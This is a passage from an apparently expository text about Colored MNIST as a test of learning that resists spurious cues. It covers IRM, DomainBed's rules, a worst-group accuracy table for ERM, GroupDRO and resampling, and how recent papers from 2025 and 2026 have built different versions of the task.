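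Knowing the cue also makes the problem artificially easy, because anyone can remove the colour from the digits. A plain network then scores 73%, more than IRM. DomainBed forbids such shortcuts on its two digit collections for this reason. A method that passes the test without removing the colour can ignore one simple cue whose strength varied in training. This is weak evidence that it would find several unknown cues.

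Arjovsky and colleagues mention that mixing the writers in MNIST discarded information about what stays the same from one writer to another. QMNIST records the writers, so researchers could build a more natural test by using groups of writers as environments instead of colours. The misleading cues would then come from the handwriting itself, but they would be unlabelled.

### Coloured digits in 2025 and 2026

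Many recent papers use coloured digits to test methods that use group labels, where a group is a combination of digit label and colour. They report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group where the method does worst. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) compares its own method with several others as the colour becomes a stronger cue, and the table gives the worst-group accuracy of three of the others. GroupDRO gives more weight to groups with high loss, and resampling changes how often each kind of image appears in training.

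| Strength of the colour cue | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.9% | 7.8% | 10.1% | 8.5% |
| GroupDRO | 73.1% | 72.7% | 70.7% | 38.7% |
| Resampling | 72.2% | 70.8% | 70.7% | 45.4% |

When the colour cue's strength is 95% or lower, simple resampling comes close to the 75% limit of the original recipe, so the task leaves little room for a better method. At 99%, few training images go against the cue, and accuracy falls sharply. Resampling's result at 99% had a margin of error of 10 points, which is too wide to establish that it beats GroupDRO.

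The name Colored MNIST now covers several tasks. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) uses all ten digits and an 80% colour cue, while *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) uses only 0s and 1s and makes green 0s rare. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) keeps the original design but has only one training environment, with a 90% cue, so IRM would have no second environment to compare. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) presents the training images as a sequence and changes the strength of the cue halfway through. Accuracies from these versions are not comparable without checking how each version was built.

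Two other papers use coloured digits to study new questions. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025) compares optimisers, the procedures that update a network's weights, by training an MLP on digits whose background colour matches the label 99% of the time. In *Shortcut to Nowhere* (2026), a network estimates the rotation angle of a 2 instead of classifying digits. Each of four background colours is associated with one 45-degree range, which contains 450 of that colour's 600 training images.

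Both papers choose or check their settings in ways that require knowing that colour is misleading. The comparison of optimisers selects the settings with the best accuracy balanced across the colour groups, and the validation images for the rotation task contain every colour equally often at every angle.
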